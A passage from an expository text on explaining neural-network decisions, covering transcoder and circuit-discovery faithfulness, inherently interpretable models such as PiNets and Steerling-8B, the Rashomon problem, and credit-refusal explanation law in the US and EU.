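The replacement model is a parallel reconstruction because it is built by a separate training procedure. It is more constrained than a list of reasons because it has to match the network's values at each layer. If someone mistook selection sort for bubble sort, a similar test would expose the mistake after one round, when the two programs hold different lists. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, makes a similar point about sorting but shows that a transcoder can still get the computation within a single layer wrong.

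In Olah's example, the original network takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. It does this with two hidden units per input:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Most of the training data are random. Each input is either 0 or a number between −1 and 1, chosen independently of the others. A transcoder trained on the random data alone learns almost exactly the two units per input that the network uses.

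Olah then made one example appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the data. This example, p, has a 1 for each of the first three inputs and 0 for all the others. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responds specifically to p:

contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the part inside ReLU is 3 − 2 = 1 when the input is p, so the feature correctly outputs p. When only one of the three inputs is 1, the feature is off. The ordinary features for the three inputs also shift to stay off for p, because otherwise the output would be too large. The transcoder therefore uses one active feature for p instead of three, which lowers the penalty.

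The transcoder gives the right output for p for the wrong reason. A graph based on it would make it look as if the network had memorised p, when the network takes absolute values and treats p like any other input. The mistake shows up if we lower the first input from 1 to 0.9. In the original network, only the first output falls. In the transcoder, the extra feature falls to 0.9 and lowers all three outputs, provided that the ordinary features stay off.

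Such features appear only if the data contain a repeated example and training favours having few active features. Both conditions are common in practice. Language models do memorise some texts, so a feature of this kind in a real transcoder may be correct, and examining the transcoder alone would not show whether it is.

Olah's suggested remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the original network at p, only the entries that link an input to its own output are nonzero. For the extra feature, each of the first three inputs affects all three outputs. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

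extra penalty = ‖Jacobian of the MLP − Jacobian of the transcoder‖²

Calculating the full tables for a real model would take a great deal of computation, but a program can estimate the difference with little computation by using random directions. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature and slightly distorted the ordinary ones.

The remedy may not transfer easily to language models. A transcoder could satisfy the new penalty with barely active features that have steep slopes. Also, if a real network spreads concepts over shared units, its Jacobian will contain side effects that a good explanation should leave out, so a perfect match is undesirable. Olah presents all this as preliminary and asks readers to treat it like an early experiment described by a colleague at a lab meeting.

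### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

Networks often repeat a computation over several layers, each strengthening the same signal. A cross-layer transcoder can replace these repetitions with one feature, which makes the graph much shorter. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all representing Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But the per-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the shorter graph omits. Ameisen and colleagues say that if this interaction also occurs in the original network, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here.

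In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a network whose steps the researchers had set by hand. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four units:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

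If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer has a single unit, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore computes the answer in two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

With enough pressure to keep features inactive, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph drawn from this transcoder shows the inputs leading straight to the answer. But cutting the link between the layers in the original network destroys the answer, so the graph leaves out a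 real step, which transcoders trained separately for each layer did find.

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because writing to extra layers adds little to an active feature's penalty. The penalty depends on the combined size of all the weights with which a feature writes. A feature that writes to four layers with a strength of 1 each has a combined size of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, while four separate features with a strength of 1 each have a total of 4. A transcoder can therefore lower its penalty by doing as much as possible in its early layers, whether or not the original network works that way.

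Whether this happens in real language models is less certain, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in the graphs from separate transcoders it was spread fairly evenly. The Gemma transcoders came from different sources, however, so differences in training may explain some of that contrast.

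The two kinds of transcoder also gave different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". According to the cross-layer graph, the model had simply memorised "sell". The other graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked with features for words about selling. These verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised.

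This is fairly strong evidence that the verb features correspond to something in the original network, and the researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer graph. It does not show that the rest of the graph built from the separate transcoders is right. The researchers acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table here and that some of the intermediate steps may be artefacts of the separate transcoders.

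Readers of an online write-up disagreed about how much the result matters. One wanted to see inputs other than +1 and −1 for which the transcoder gives the wrong output, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A researcher replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still work differently, since there is more than one way to multiply. Another reader argued that a single layer could compute the whole expression, and that the licence example might only show that the transcoder had missed a feature. The reply was that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and the original takes two steps.

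As a remedy, the researchers had suggested penalising the weights to each layer separately, so that writing to four layers would incur four times the penalty of writing to one. A reader who had briefly tried this on Qwen 3 models replied that they saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. Limiting how many layers a feature can write to is another option, but the researchers had not tested it.

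### Several circuits for one behaviour

Many researchers look for a network's internal steps without circuit tracing. They search the original network for a circuit, a subset of its parts and connections that reproduces a behaviour on its own. This avoids the need for a replacement model, but many different subsets may reproduce the same behaviour.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three units each, the network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logical operations such as AND and OR. XOR can be expressed, for example, as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". On average, each circuit had about 536 readings.

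They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. To test a match, they took internal values from a run on one input, inserted them into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 ways to match them to the network. Incompatible explanations can therefore both pass a strict intervention test.

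The problem grew with the size of the network. Increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

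*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. When a sequence recurred in the prompt, the models had to copy the word that had followed it earlier. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and added a control group that mixed the bands. For each model they extracted three circuits per group, 75 in total. The extraction program replaces the signal on one connection at a time with a signal from a scrambled prompt, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes.

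Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but repeated extractions for the same frequency band differed nearly as much. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, against 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Connections found for only one band also helped with the other bands, 81% to 97% as much as with their own. When the researchers swapped internal values between prompts from different bands, the four larger models produced the word from the other prompt at least 94% of the time.

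A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. To check for this, the researchers trained small models on a task where one cue called for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised pair. In six of these models, they first confirmed by intervention that the two rules relied on different parts. The same extraction program then found circuits with little in common, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can evidently detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

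### Redundancy or a weak method

A network with backup routes has several circuits for the same behaviour. In the "either suffices" loan network, low income and high debt are each enough for a refusal. A program that tests factors one at a time, and removes each one only if the score stays at 8, will keep debt if it tests income first and income if it tests debt first, because removing both would lower the score to 2. Either result gives a sufficient reason but doesn't show that there is a second one. The redundancy here is in the network, and the method is wrong to present one route as the only one.

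Other variation comes from the method itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that most of a circuit's connections could change between extractions for the same band, even though the network had not changed. They distinguish this instability from variation that could arise because several minimal circuits are equally good or because the network contains independent routes. Their results directly support instability and equally good circuits. The results are also consistent with independent routes, but proving those would require disabling several circuits in a targeted way.

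One of their results suggests that any such routes are not completely separate. Disabling the extracted circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to almost zero in the rest, whereas a full backup should have kept working. More likely, the alternative circuits share some essential connections and differ in the rest. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five groups were enough to recover nearly all of a circuit's accuracy in the four larger models.

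Loose testing can make a circuit seem more complete than it is. Many studies test a circuit with all the outgoing connections from its parts, including those that the extraction program deleted. This raised the measured accuracy of the connections common to all five groups by 22 to 85 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing only the selected connections, and extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping only what appears in most runs. The many logical readings in the XOR network need a different remedy, because they arise even when the circuit is fixed. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out.

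For some purposes, researchers may not need to choose a single circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, for example, compares networks using the internal values of altered versions of each one. On a task that involves working out who received something in a sentence, the average similarity score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, against 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the altered versions were made by changing parts outside those circuits, so the test still depends on the earlier studies having found the parts that matter.

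## Networks whose explanation produces the prediction

The methods described so far take a finished network and try to recover how it works. The alternative is to build a network that computes its prediction from the explanation. For example, if a bank's network first calculates how many points each factor contributes and then adds them up to get the score, nobody has to reconstruct the points afterwards.

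### Rudin's case for readable models

The best-known argument for such designs is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in a journal in 2019. Its main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The COMPAS formula is a trade secret and uses more than 130 factors. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

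A program called CORELS found a much shorter model using data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

- aged 18 to 20 and male
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- more than three earlier offences

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. The rules have similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS. To explain a prediction, we point to the rule that applied, which is also how the model made it. CORELS finds such lists by minimising

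share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed problems in the data that the team could fix. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead entered a readable additive model, which did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

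Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. Deep networks do much better on images, where a single pixel means little. For images, Rudin points to a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It scores each species by adding up the weighted similarities, and is about as accurate as the ordinary network it is based on.

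### After, beside or before the prediction

A network and its attributions can fit together in three ways:

- **After:** application → hidden units → score. A separate program then queries the network → attributions.
- **Beside:** application → hidden units → score, and also hidden units → attributions.
- **Before:** application → hidden units → attributions → score.

SHAP and LIME produce their attributions after the prediction. A single network can produce both together, but the score still doesn't depend on the attributions. For example, we could add a branch to the "both needed" loan network that reads its hidden unit and outputs a number for each factor. We could then train the branch to imitate reasons written by loan officers without changing any score. Requiring the numbers to add up to the score would not help much, because 3, 3 and 2 add up to 8, and so do 0, 0 and 8.

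We can distinguish the designs by overwriting the attribution for low income with zero. The score changes only if the network calculates it from the attributions. Attributions from a side branch may still be right, but the network would predict equally well if they were wrong, which is why Lobet and Chiaromonte class them with post-hoc rationalisations.

### Coefficients that build the prediction

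Lobet and Chiaromonte call an explanation "aligned" if it meets three conditions. The attributions must be part of the model, they must lead directly to the prediction through a simple operation, and they must apply to features that people can fully understand. Their design, the PiNet (pointwise-interpretable network), calculates

prediction = a + b × Σ πᵢ(x) × zᵢ

Here zᵢ is an understandable feature, πᵢ(x) is its coefficient, and a and b are an optional shift and scale. An ordinary linear model uses the same coefficients for every case. In a PiNet, an encoder extracts information from the input x, and a decoder turns it into new coefficients for each case. The network then multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. The researchers call the multiplication a "second look" at the data.

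We can write "both needed" in this form in at least two ways:

- Version 1: score = (3D) × L + (3L) × D + 2 × A
- Version 2: score = (6D) × L + 0 × D + 2 × A

Both versions give all eight possible applicants the same scores as the original network. For our applicant, the coefficients for low income, high debt and change of address are 3, 3 and 2 in version 1, and 6, 0 and 2 in version 2. Both explanations are aligned, because each network actually adds up those numbers.

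They can still mislead the applicant. The coefficients of version 1 match the Shapley values and, like them, understate how much a higher income would help, because correcting the income also reduces the coefficient for debt to zero. The explanation accurately describes the mechanism of the last step, but the applicant can't use it to predict what happens when the inputs change.

A network can also satisfy the formula with coefficients that don't work as an explanation. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect whether a picture of simple shapes contained a triangle. The coefficients form a map of the picture that should highlight any triangles. A version with a very simple decoder was highly accurate at detection, but its maps located the triangles little better than chance. The encoder had apparently computed the answer and passed it through the coefficients in a form that made no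 visual sense.

Decoders designed for images gave much better maps. Before any adjustment, these maps beat Grad-CAM's, the post-hoc method used for comparison. Once the researchers tuned a cut-off for each method, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with extra techniques, such as averaging several networks. Showing the network the correct maps for 25 pictures, 3% of its training examples, also improved the maps substantially. The researchers report no loss of accuracy, but training took about twice as long.

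They then trained a PiNet on satellite images labelled only with the number of flooded pixels in each. Its map of the water overlapped with hand-drawn maps by 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.332 for a similar network trained on the hand-drawn maps. This is a good result for a network trained without the water's location. But the task suits the formula unusually well, because a flooded area is the sum of its flooded pixels, and few decisions about loans or language have such an obvious breakdown.

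### A language model with named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the idea to text. They argue that standard training rewards only correct predictions, so nothing in it ties an explanation to the computation. They attribute the weaknesses of probes, word deletion and chains of thought to this missing tie. Their argument shows that post-hoc explanations aren't guaranteed to match the computation, though some can still be correct. For example, swapping "Texas" for "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model trained in the usual way, confirmed part of a post-hoc explanation of that model.

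Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens. The team at Guide Labs first built a library of 33,732 labels, mostly topics such as "academic and commercial publishing", and used another program to label the training text with them. Just before Steerling chooses a token, it splits its internal state into three parts:

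internal state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts come from the library. The model learns about three times as many unknown concepts for itself, and the residual is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, the score for each possible token splits in the same way. The contribution of known concept i to token y is

kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W_y)

where kᵢ is how active the concept is, Kᵢ is the concept's vector and W_y is the token's output vector.

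Madsen and colleagues describe this split as exact, but it would be exact even if the concepts were random, because they define the residual as the internal state minus the two concept parts. The corrections in circuit tracing guarantee an exact match in the same way. Training makes the model use the concepts by randomly switching off some of the residual, so that the model can't depend on it. The researchers tried removing the residual completely, but the model lost too much capability.

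They report that concepts account for 88% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score, but that figure includes unknown concepts. If the known concepts contributed 2 points, the unknown ones 2.5 and the residual 0.5, the figure would be 90%, though concepts in the library would account for only 40%.

The model's other two kinds of attribution are further from the causal path. Its input attributions come from integrated gradients, with a hidden token as the baseline. Steerling trained on many hidden tokens, so this baseline is much more natural than a vector of zeros. But the method still runs after the prediction and passes through blends of hidden and real tokens, which the model did not train on. Its results can also differ from the effect of removing a token, which the researchers say they want to measure, as they did for low income in "both needed".

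For training-data attribution, the program searches an index of about 11 billion passages for ones that resemble the output. The index uses vectors from a different model, so another small network has to translate Steerling's internal state before the search. Madsen and colleagues state that the results show which passages resemble the output, not which ones caused it.

After the main training run, the researchers added concept vectors to the model's internal state to steer what it wrote. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, a problem they link to rarer concepts. They then trained the model to respond to these added vectors. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average presence of the chosen concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the quality of the writing from 0.97 to 1.06.

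### Results against ordinary models

Madsen and colleagues measured the penalty for including concepts by training smaller models with and without them, over a thousandfold range of computation. These included both diffusion models and conventional models that predict the next token. They conclude that the penalty is small and stays constant with scale. The concept parts take up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but 4% of Steerling. Losses fell faster with computation in the models with concepts, but the researchers attribute this to the library overloading the smallest ones, so it isn't evidence that concepts help.

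The full-size model did reasonably well against older open models of similar size. The averages below are percentages, and the two columns use different sets of tests:

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

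Steerling's base model scores about 6 points below the average of the other five, and the instruction-trained version about 12 points below. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the concepts, because the other models used different data and 2 to 16 times as much computation. A mistake unrelated to the concepts also lowered Steerling's general-knowledge scores. Late in the main run, the researchers hid too much of the text during training, and they had to repair the damage afterwards.

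### Many equally accurate models

Suppose that a network's explanation is completely faithful. The bank could still have trained another network that was just as accurate and had different reasons. This is the Rashomon problem. As *Can we Agree?* (2023) recounts, the statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film, which shows one crime from four perspectives. A Rashomon set contains all the models that perform nearly as well as the best one:

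loss of the model ≤ loss of the best model + ε

The loss measures a model's errors, and ε is the largest difference we are willing to ignore. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that some researchers measure the loss on the training data and others on new data.

The explanations within a set can differ widely. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes a set of models with nearly identical accuracy in which the same feature ranked first in one model and 11th out of 20 in another. The two PiNet versions of "both needed" are an extreme case, since they give the same prediction for every applicant but their explanations differ on whether high debt counted.

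A faithful explanation is still a correct answer for an applicant who asks why this particular network refused the loan, but the bank's choice of network is arbitrary. This problem is more serious for someone who wants to learn about borrowers in general, because one model's reliance on debt doesn't show that debt leads to default. The applicant also has grounds for complaint if another equally accurate network would have approved the loan.

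Rudin draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. If a data set allows many accurate models, there is a good chance that at least one is readable. This would explain why readable models so often match black boxes in accuracy, but it is a plausibility argument. Even if a readable model exists, finding it can be computationally hard.

Madsen and colleagues try to reduce the arbitrariness by fixing the library of concepts, the baseline and the rule for adding up contributions before training. The explanations from two training runs are then at least in the same terms. They can still differ, as they do for the two PiNets, which use the same three features and the same formula.

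### How the network computes the concepts

Rudin's three rules use age and earlier offences, which anyone can check against a record. Most newer designs include values that the network has to compute. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that a PiNet moves the black box from the features to the coefficients. The applicant can see that low income counted for 3 points, but not that it would have counted for nothing without the debt. Lobet and Chiaromonte object to concept-based models because people have to decide what the learned features mean. In Steerling, nearly all of the computation happens before the concepts appear, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

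A concept can also carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, a bank's network might have a concept named "unstable income" that is also slightly more active for people from poor districts, because this improves the network's predictions. The statement "unstable income added 3 points" would then be arithmetically correct, but it would hide the role of the district.

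To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced Steerling's own concept activations with the correct labels during the main training run. They phased this out in the next stage because no labels are available when people use the model. Their measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts later rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

The researchers also checked the concepts' names. In a blind test, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of a concept's labelled texts. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants scored 3.50. For the trained model, a language model judged whether the tokens each concept promotes match its name, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. Neither check would reveal the bank's problem, because neither examines what makes a concept active. A tester could examine that by changing only the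 district on an application and seeing whether "unstable income" changes too. The named concept gives the tester a specific value to watch, but tracing why it changed would require the same post-hoc methods as for any other network.

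## How users and the law rely on stated reasons

An applicant refused credit can't change one figure and run the bank's network again, so they have to decide from the refusal letter whether to pay down debt, dispute a record or complain to a regulator. A model's explanations can also affect whether people who work with it every day accept its answers.

### The law-school example

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" because the explanation program looks for a simple rule that fits a decision, and a bank or school then presents this rule as the reason.

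Their example is a fictional law school that admits students based on their undergraduate grade average, or GPA, which goes up to 4.0, and their score on the LSAT, an entrance test with a maximum of 180. They invented 150 students in two groups. The admissible students average 168 on the LSAT and 3.7 in GPA, and the inadmissible ones average 162 and 3.3. A linear model, which divides the groups with a straight line, misclassified nine students, while a small neural network, which divides them with a curve, misclassified six.

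The school explains the network's decisions by fitting a straight line to part of the curve, as LIME does. The line almost matches the curve around a test score of 165 and a GPA of 3.6, but is far from it at a test score of 175. A student with a score of 175 would conclude from the line that a GPA of about 3.0 is enough, when the network's minimum is 3.4.

LIME would normally fit a separate line for each student, so this student should get a better one. Babic and Cohen accept that but think it makes the insincerity plainer. In their example, one line correctly rejects a student with a test score of 170 but would admit other students whom the network rejects. A second line rejects those students but would admit the first. If the students compared letters, they would find that the rule in one letter doesn't fit the decision in another.

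However, different lines don't necessarily contradict each other. In the first toy loan network, another $10,000 of income adds six points for one applicant and two for another, and both figures are correct. Applicants can easily mistake a local figure for a general rule, because an ordinary letter doesn't tell them how much their own figures could change before the explanation stopped holding.

### What the applicant can't do with the reasons

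Babic and Cohen think people want explanations largely to decide what to do next. They imagine someone waiting outside a cinema for a friend who is late. On the phone, the friend's partner suggests a work emergency. This is consistent with the facts, but so are heavy traffic and a sick relative, so the person still doesn't know whether to buy two tickets, wait for a later showing or go in alone. Similarly, learning that a low test score would be consistent with the decision doesn't help a rejected student choose between studying for the test and taking more courses.

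The recipient also has trouble judging whether an explanation is true. In another of their examples, a judge refuses parole and the defendant asks the clerk why. The clerk goes through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the missing diploma as the reason. The clerk could also have noticed that they all wore blue T-shirts. Nobody would believe the T-shirt story, but the diploma sounds like something a judge would care about, so campaigners might waste time attacking the judge's reliance on diplomas. Most people who get such an explanation can't compare it with other people's, so they have little chance of finding out whether it is true.

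The clerk resembles some explanation programs more than others. A program that compares an applicant with the average customer works as the clerk does, from a pattern in the data. LIME and the marginal version of SHAP can submit the same defendant to the model with only the diploma changed, which is like asking the judge about a hypothetical case. If the diploma made no difference, these two methods would normally give it no credit. The conditional version of SHAP could still credit the diploma, as it credits the district in a network that uses only income.

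Explanations also affect how people assign blame. Babic and Cohen describe a patient who is placed low on a kidney waiting list and given an explanation that cites age and gender. The patient may reasonably want to condemn the algorithm as sexist, but a post-hoc explanation can't establish that gender lowered the ranking. It can also omit gender when gender did matter. Nicholson Price, reviewing their article for Jotwell in 2025, extends the worry to chatbots, since users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer but have no good reason to trust its reply.

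### Hadfield's objection

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that people who ask for reasons mainly want a justification. On this view, a bank may give any reason that is true of the applicant and that the community's rules accept, such as a low credit score, even if the bank's model based its decision on something else. Mathilde Cohen, another legal scholar, had made a similar argument about judges. She uses a philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, and normative reasons, which justify the act. Cohen argues that the law rarely requires judges to disclose their motivating reasons.

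Babic and Cohen reply that a justification doesn't help anyone predict what will happen next time. They imagine two navy pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but reports that the gap between the planes had grown too large, which would also have been a good reason. The next time they meet thick cloud, the second pilot doesn't expect the leader to slow down, and they may collide.

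They also imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse, but never applies this standard to white defendants. Each sentence has an acceptable justification, but the pattern is discriminatory. This is a strong reason not to settle for justifications. Knowing the judge's motive is one remedy. Another is to compare many sentences, as Norvig proposed for machine decisions, which would expose the pattern whatever reasons the judge gave.

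Babic and Cohen's last reply is that we can fairly demand more of algorithms than of judges. People often don't know their own motives, so the law can't insist that judges report them. But developers can choose a model whose reasons we can inspect, and Babic and Cohen conclude that we should not tolerate insincere explanations from algorithms. They call an algorithm's reason motivating if it causally connects the inputs to the prediction, so that changing the inputs in the stated way changes the outcome. A complete what-if table for a three-factor loan network would seem to meet that test even if a separate program compiled it.

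### Readable models and their cost

The models they prefer are ones that an ordinary person can follow, such as short decision trees and weighted sums of a few inputs. For the law school they suggest admitting every student for whom

LSAT / 100 + GPA / 2 > 3.5

A student with a test score of 165 and a GPA of 3.6 gets 1.65 + 1.8 = 3.45 and just misses. The student can work out that a test score above 170 or a GPA above 3.7 would be enough. Babic and Cohen then add two minimums, a GPA of 3.7 and a test score of 164. A better test score alone no longer helps this student, and the student can see that from the rule too.

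In their invented data, the simpler model makes three more mistakes in 150, an error rate of 6% instead of 4%. Even this may overstate the difference. If the two groups of students are normally distributed and equally spread out, the best possible boundary between them is a straight line, and a curve can do better only by fitting chance variation in the sample.

Requiring a model to be readable can make it less accurate. Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable one can at most equal the best overall. With 10,000 facts about each applicant, even a simple threshold rule would be useless as a guide to action. In image recognition and genetic forecasting, where models can have millions of inputs, a readable model may be much less accurate. However, Rudin presents evidence that readable models are often just as accurate on ordinary tables of data.

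Babic and Cohen therefore do not propose a general ban on opaque models, because they think it would hold back innovation. They want developers to start with a readable model and move to an opaque one only if there is evidence that it suits the task better. For criminal justice and organ allocation, they would accept a readable model even if everyone agreed that it made worse decisions. This is a serious drawback for organ allocation, because some organs would go to patients who benefit less from them. They argue that patients who are not given an organ can at least see why and appeal.

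### American refusal notices

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before neural networks were common. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't simply report that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. Under the official interpretations, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretations also state that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

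A list of top factors fits this wording closely if it contains only unfavourable factors. The list must also be accurate, which rules out some lists. A lender that used conditional SHAP and named a district the network ignores would be citing a factor it had not scored. A lender that explained the "either suffices" network by occlusion would name the change of address first, which would be hard to defend as the principal reason.

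The interpretations also require lenders to disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The example given is the age of a car. On this reading, the lender in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation couldn't omit an overlong credit history from the letter just because that reason sounds absurd.

However, a letter can comply and still leave the applicant unsure what to do. "Low income" and "high debt" are accurate, specific reasons for all three loan networks. The lender doesn't have to explain how the factors work, so it doesn't have to say whether correcting one would be enough.

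The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued guidance on credit decisions based on complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A law-firm commentary published by JD Supra took it to mean that lenders must understand their models well enough to give clear and accurate reasons, including when they use somebody else's model. In a second circular (2023), the CFPB said that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons don't accurately and specifically describe why they refused the loan.

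The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* describes several withdrawn items on refusals based on AI or complex credit models. The withdrawal did not repeal the act or the regulation, so the duty to give specific principal reasons remains. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents. It suggests that companies record how their policies follow the law itself.

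### The EU right to information about the logic

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer the required information, and a second court then asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to provide.

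According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the firm used and how. The Court suggests it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it. A full description of every step isn't enough either, according to lawyer Thomas Helbing's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

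A list of top factors gives much less than this. It omits low-ranked data that the system used, and it doesn't explain how the system used the rest. For the "both needed" network, an explanation along the Court's lines might be: "We used your income, your debt and your recent change of address. We would have approved the loan if either your income or your debt had been within our limits." For "either suffices", the second sentence would have to be: "We would have approved the loan only if both your income and your debt had been within our limits." SHAP gives the same scores in both cases, so the bank couldn't write either sentence from those scores alone.

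The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a reason that merely fits the decision, which Hadfield would allow. But the Court doesn't appear to require an explanation to be faithful to the network's internal mechanism. Its suggestion about different data concerns the system's behaviour, and the same statement would be true of two networks that behave identically, even if their hidden units differed.

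A company can't avoid the duty simply by claiming a trade secret. If it believes the information contains one, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court also held that a member state may not make a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including those used to assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the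 decision's "main elements". The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR may take precedence for a fully automated refusal.

A bank could plausibly argue that its top factors are the "main elements" of a refusal, because the article, unlike the Court's interpretation of the GDPR, doesn't mention principles "actually applied" or how the system used each piece of data. The list wouldn't cover the system's role, though, so the applicant would also need to know, for example, whether a loan officer reviewed the score and could have overruled it.

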